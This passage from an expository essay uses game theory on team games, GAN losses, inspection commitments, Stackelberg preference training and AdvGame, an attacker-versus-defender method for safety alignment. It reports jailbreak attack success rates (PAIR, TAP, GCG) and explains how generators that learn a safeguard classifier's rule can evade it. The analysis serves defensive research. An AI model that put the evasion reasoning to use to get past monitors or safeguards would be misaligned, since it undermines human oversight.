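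*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* describes a team as a single player with imperfect recall, where one part of the player does not know what the other has done. Under an equal mixture of the plans "both play 0" and "both play 1", the teammates' bits always match. Teammates who randomise independently can carry out either plan but not this mixture, so the set of joint distributions they can produce is not convex.

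A coin flip that both teammates can see but the opponent cannot removes the gap. The teammates play 0 on heads and 1 on tails, and win half the time even when they commit first. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) matches a correlated team strategy to a mixed strategy of one player. According to *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025), teammates who can correlate their play count as one player because their payoffs are identical. If their payoffs differed, a shared coin would not be enough.

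Three teammates who must all differ from the opponent's bit win 12.5% of the time if they randomise independently and 50% of the time if they share a coin flip. Brice and colleagues study a case in between, where each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third teammate cannot see. The best plan is for each teammate to play 1 if both numbers they can see are at least about 0.347, and 0 otherwise. The team then wins about 27.8% of the time, slightly more than the 25% it would win if one pair used its shared number and the third teammate randomised alone.

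Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, worked out how bad this can get. If a team has k members with two actions each and faces opponents who share randomness, acting independently can cost it up to

$$1-2^{1-k}$$

on a scale where a loss counts −1 and a win 1. That is 1/2 for two members and 3/4 for three, exactly the costs in the bit-picking games. If neither team has a shared coin, the gap between committing last and committing first can be twice as large.

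### How Eva keeps score

Hugh and Arthur are a team, but whether they need a shared coin depends on what Eva judges. Suppose Eva scores each output separately, as a GAN discriminator does. Write $p_H$ and $p_A$ for the distributions of Hugh's and Arthur's outputs, and D(x) for Eva's estimate of the probability that output x is Hugh's. The payoff is

$$V=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_H}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_A}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

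Hugh's choice affects only one term and Arthur's only the other, so no product of their probabilities appears and V is linear in the pair $(p_H,p_A)$. The set of such pairs is convex even without shared randomness, and the payoff is concave in D. If there are finitely many possible outputs, the two values are equal by Fan's theorem, and Christiano's claim holds.

In the version with payoffs of 1 and −1, however, Eva sees the two outputs together and decides which is which. The probability of a pair $(h, a)$ is $p_H(h)\,p_A(a)$, and that product can bring the gap back. Suppose Hugh and Arthur can each write in English or French, and Eva has the capacity to learn how people and machines differ in only one language. Eva can tell who wrote each text if at least one is in that language, because identifying one author also identifies the other. Otherwise, Eva has to guess.

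| What Eva judges | V if Hugh and Arthur commit first | V if Eva commits first |
|---|---|---|
| The pair, no shared coin | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| The pair, shared coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each text separately | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the top row, Hugh and Arthur escape only when they happen to choose the same language and it is not Eva's. In the bottom row, Eva gets 1/2 for each correct label and −1/2 for each wrong one, so it does not matter whether the two languages match. A designer who wants Eva to judge pairs can close the gap by giving Hugh and Arthur the same random seed and hiding it from Eva.

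The order of play also doesn't matter if Hugh and Arthur can both produce the same distribution of successful outputs. When they do, no rule for judging them separately or in pairs beats chance. Eva can guarantee the chance result by guessing, so these strategies form a saddle point, with or without a shared coin. The order can matter only if Hugh and Arthur have no such distribution in common and Eva is too limited to exploit the difference reliably.

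### What Hugh can learn from Eva's model

Even when both orders of play give the same value, letting Hugh inspect a trained classifier can hurt Eva. In the language example, Eva gets 1/2 by committing first only if it picks its language at random and the others know the probabilities but not the draw. A trained classifier is the result of that draw, so if Hugh reads it and Arthur learns the same thing through training, both write in the other language and V falls to 0. Inspection is safe for Eva only when a single classifier does as well as the best mixture of classifiers. This is true for the linear scores in Abbeel and Ng's setting, because the average of two linear scores is also linear, but it may be false for a network of fixed size.

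Even an optimal model may give Hugh no information. In the star example, suppose Hugh and Arthur play alike when neither collects a star. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the value is then 0, and Eva can guarantee it either by always guessing at random or by calling anyone with a star human and guessing otherwise. Both rules are optimal for a player who commits first, but only the second shows Hugh what to avoid. Swapping the order of play preserves the value but doesn't determine which rule Eva will learn. Christiano's plan needs the second rule, so a designer would have to reward Eva for exposing differences that Hugh might show, as well as for winning.

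Premise 4 concerns learning ability, not convexity. Christiano acknowledges that weaker learners need repeated rounds, and that an Eva trained only against Arthur's latest strategy could cycle indefinitely. A learner able to "see where this is going" would need few rounds, which is useful when each demonstration takes human time.

### When the generator changes its loss

In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) describes the equilibrium of the original GAN game as a saddle point of the discriminator's loss. With the *non-saturating* loss, a variant for early training, the generator instead minimises −log D(G(z)). The two players then no longer share a single payoff, so the minimax theorem does not apply.

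If the generator can produce any distribution, the change does no harm at the solution. Against a fixed discriminator, both losses favour producing only the highest-scoring outputs, so a discriminator that commits first should still give every output 1/2. If the generator commits first and the discriminator answers optimally, the non-saturating loss is the average over the data of r log(1 + r), where r is $p_g/p_{\text{data}}$. This function is convex, so the loss is lowest when r is 1 everywhere, which means that the generator matches the data. (A generator that produces outputs absent from the data has an infinite loss.)

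A limited generator can reach a different outcome. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, the discriminator's scores range from 0.001 to 0.999, and the generator must choose between two settings.

| Generator | Original payoff V | Non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only cats | −0.96 | 1.10 |
| 45% cats, 45% dogs, 10% blurs | −1.31 | 1.27 |

Both columns assume the best discriminator for each generator, and lower values are better for the generator. The varied generator with some blurs does better in the original game, while the generator that no longer produces dogs does better in the non-saturating game. The discriminator gives blurs a score near zero, and the logarithm in the non-saturating loss turns this into a heavy penalty. Missing dogs raise that loss much less, because it averages only over what the generator produces. Actual training follows neither order exactly, but the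 example shows that the non-saturating loss can change the goal as well as the gradients.

### The advantage of committing first

Going first in a zero-sum game can only be a disadvantage, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) puts it, but it can help when the players' goals are not opposed.

Suppose an inspector decides whether to check a firm, and the firm decides whether to follow a rule. A check costs the inspector 1 if the firm complies and 2 if it does not. An unchecked violation costs the inspector 4. The firm pays 1 to comply, 4 if the inspector catches a violation, and nothing if a violation goes unchecked. If both decide at once, the only equilibrium has the inspector checking a quarter of the time and the firm violating the rule a third of the time, at an average cost to the inspector of 4/3. If the inspector instead announces a checking rate just above one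 quarter and sticks to it, the firm always complies, and the inspector's cost falls to about 1/4. The checking rate is almost the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the firm knowing the rate in advance and responding to it.

In the announced version, the inspector would save money by skipping the checks once the firm complies. A good commitment therefore need not be a best response to the other player's strategy, as it would have to be in a Nash equilibrium.

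Jessica Taylor suggested an adversarial learning model that shows the same difference in training. The learner picks a hypothesis w from a compact convex set. An adversary then presents examples drawn from a distribution f(w), which changes continuously with w and favours examples that are hard for that hypothesis. The learner's loss on each example is convex in w. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some w\* is optimal for examples drawn from f(w\*), so retraining on those examples would not reduce the learner's expected loss.

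But w\* need not give the lowest loss. Suppose the learner chooses w between 0 and 1, the adversary responds with the example x = (1 + w)/2, and the loss is (w − x)² + x. The added x makes larger examples harder whatever w the learner chooses. A learner who starts at w = 0 and keeps retraining on the current example moves to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches the only fixed point, w = 1, where the loss is 1. At w = 0 the loss was only 0.75, because the adversary responded with an easier example.

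The discrepancy arises because this adversary has a goal other than maximising the learner's loss. An adversary that maximised the loss would send x = 1 whatever the learner did, and the learner's best choice would be w = 1. In general, if the adversary always maximises the learner's loss, every fixed point is a saddle point, so w\* minimises the worst-case loss. This is not guaranteed when the adversary has any other goal, so a learner that has stopped changing may still have a higher worst-case loss than necessary.

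### A leader and a follower in preference training

A *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, fixes the order. A leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use this structure to train language models on people's preferences. The leader writes a response y to a prompt x, and the follower reads both before writing its own response y′. With the signs converted so that the leader minimises, the payoff is

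$$V(\pi,\omega)=\mathbb E\bigl[P(y'\succ y)\bigr]+\tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here π is the leader's policy, ω(y′|x, y) is the follower's policy, and P(y′ ≻ y) is the probability that people prefer the follower's response. The KL terms, with weights τ, keep both policies close to reference models. The follower's KL term is averaged over the leader's responses.

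Without these penalties the game has a constant sum, and with them V is still convex in π and concave in ω. The minimum and maximum can therefore be swapped if both players may choose any policy. The order of play still matters within the follower's strategy, which specifies an answer for each possible y, because the follower sees the leader's draw before answering. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the follower knows only the leader's probabilities.

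The order of play matters, for example, when equal thirds of people rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If two policies choose simultaneously, each can pick the three responses with equal probability and win half the time. If the follower sees the leader's response first, it can answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and win two thirds of the time whatever probabilities the leader uses. If the groups are instead 45%, 30% and 25% of people, the leader should always write A, which limits its losses to 55% of comparisons. In the simultaneous game, it should write A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%.

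Pásztor and colleagues want to use the follower to offer a better second answer to a user who rejects the first. Suppose the groups are equal and a user likes A best. Three independent draws from an even mixture include A about 70% of the time. One response from the leader followed by two from the follower always includes A, because the follower moves through the whole cycle.

Both policies can run on one network, which acts as the follower when prompted to improve a previous answer. Training updates the two roles together, with a larger step size for the follower so that it keeps up with the leader. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies over training, not to the final ones.

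The main experiment fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters using preferences estimated from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. A preference model compared the resulting model's responses with those of the starting model, a model trained on a reward, and a model trained towards the equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

| Response | Against starting model | Against reward-trained model | Against simultaneous-game model |
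|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

The follower's revisions also beat the leader's original answers 60.5% of the time. Part of this advantage could come from having a second try, but the simultaneous-game model won only 49% of comparisons when asked to improve its own answers. The follower also improved the other models' responses without further training. Because the same kind of preference signal guided training and judged the results, these figures are stronger evidence that the game worked as designed than of what users would prefer.

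A larger test evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model on external benchmarks. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and to 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but fell to 61.9% for the follower. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the follower's longer context may be the cause, since the untrained model also did worse in that role.

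### An attacker and a defender with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops the zero-sum payoff. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate language models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt. It should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information.

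AdvGame defines the attacker's reward by swapping harmful and harmless requests in the defender's, so the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. To get this reward, the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other. Gibberish neither helps nor deflects, so it earns neither side a reward. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

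Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but their argument treats the defender as if it knew the original request. Under that assumption, a KL penalty gives the defender one best policy for each pair of request and rewritten prompt, whatever the attacker does elsewhere. The attacker's best policy against that defender is then unique too. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, however, the defender's best policy depends on how often each request produces that prompt, and so on the attacker's policy. With finitely many prompts and responses and bounded rewards, a fixed-point argument still shows that an equilibrium exists, but there may be more than one.

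In training, a judge model compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, and slowly updated averages of the two networks generate the text. The baseline, Self-RedTeam, is zero-sum and uses one network for both roles. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against models based on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last three rows, the attack method adapts to the defender after the defender has finished training.

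| Attacks | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP, adaptive | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

GCG produces unreadable strings, which AdvGame does not train against. General ability barely declined, but a second defender, based on Llama 3.1 8B, complied with only 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%.

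It is hard to tell how much the change of game contributed, because the main ablations do not include a zero-sum version with everything else unchanged. They therefore give better evidence for the full method than for its choice of payoff. One version of AdvGame keeps the separate networks and swapped rewards but scores responses one at a time, as Self-RedTeam does. It let through 14.9% of HarmBench attacks and 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks, which is better than Self-RedTeam but much worse than the full method. Without the averaged networks, the full method's rates rose to 19.9% and 49.5%. With an attacker that learned only the required format, they were 5.1% and 16.6%.

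### Fixing the order on purpose

The adaptive tests use the same order of play as deployment. A company releases a model, and attackers then study it for as long as they like. The defender is therefore the leader, even if both models were trained simultaneously. This order would not affect the defender's guarantee in a zero-sum game with a saddle point, but in a game like AdvGame the best policy to release may differ from the equilibrium policy, just as the inspector's announced rate differed from the equilibrium rate. A designer could train for this by re-optimising the attacker after each change to the defender and judging the defender by how well it does against that attacker. This takes more compute than updating both at once, and the attacker it finds may be weaker than the best one.

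The same reasoning applies to Eva if developers use the classifier as a safeguard, for example by rejecting outputs that Eva attributes to Arthur. The relevant result is the one Eva can secure after Hugh and Arthur have adapted to it. In the language example, that result is 1/2 if they know only the probabilities and 0 if they know which language Eva learned. A test in which Hugh and Arthur commit first would instead give 3/4.

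When goals are only partly opposed, committing first is worthwhile for a player who can make the commitment visible and keep it. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, so it need not do worse than in simultaneous play, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. An inspector, for example, loses the benefit if the checking rate is secret or if the inspector can quietly abandon it.

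Sometimes the order of play keeps hidden the information that the game depends on. In hidden-role games such as Mafia, one team does not know who its own members are. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) requires this uninformed team to commit to a strategy first. If the informed team committed first, the uninformed players could then agree on a password and all announce it at the start of the game. Their opponents, already committed, could not have planned to say it, so everyone's role would become public. With private communication, the two orders give equal values only in trivial cases, where hiding the roles makes no difference.
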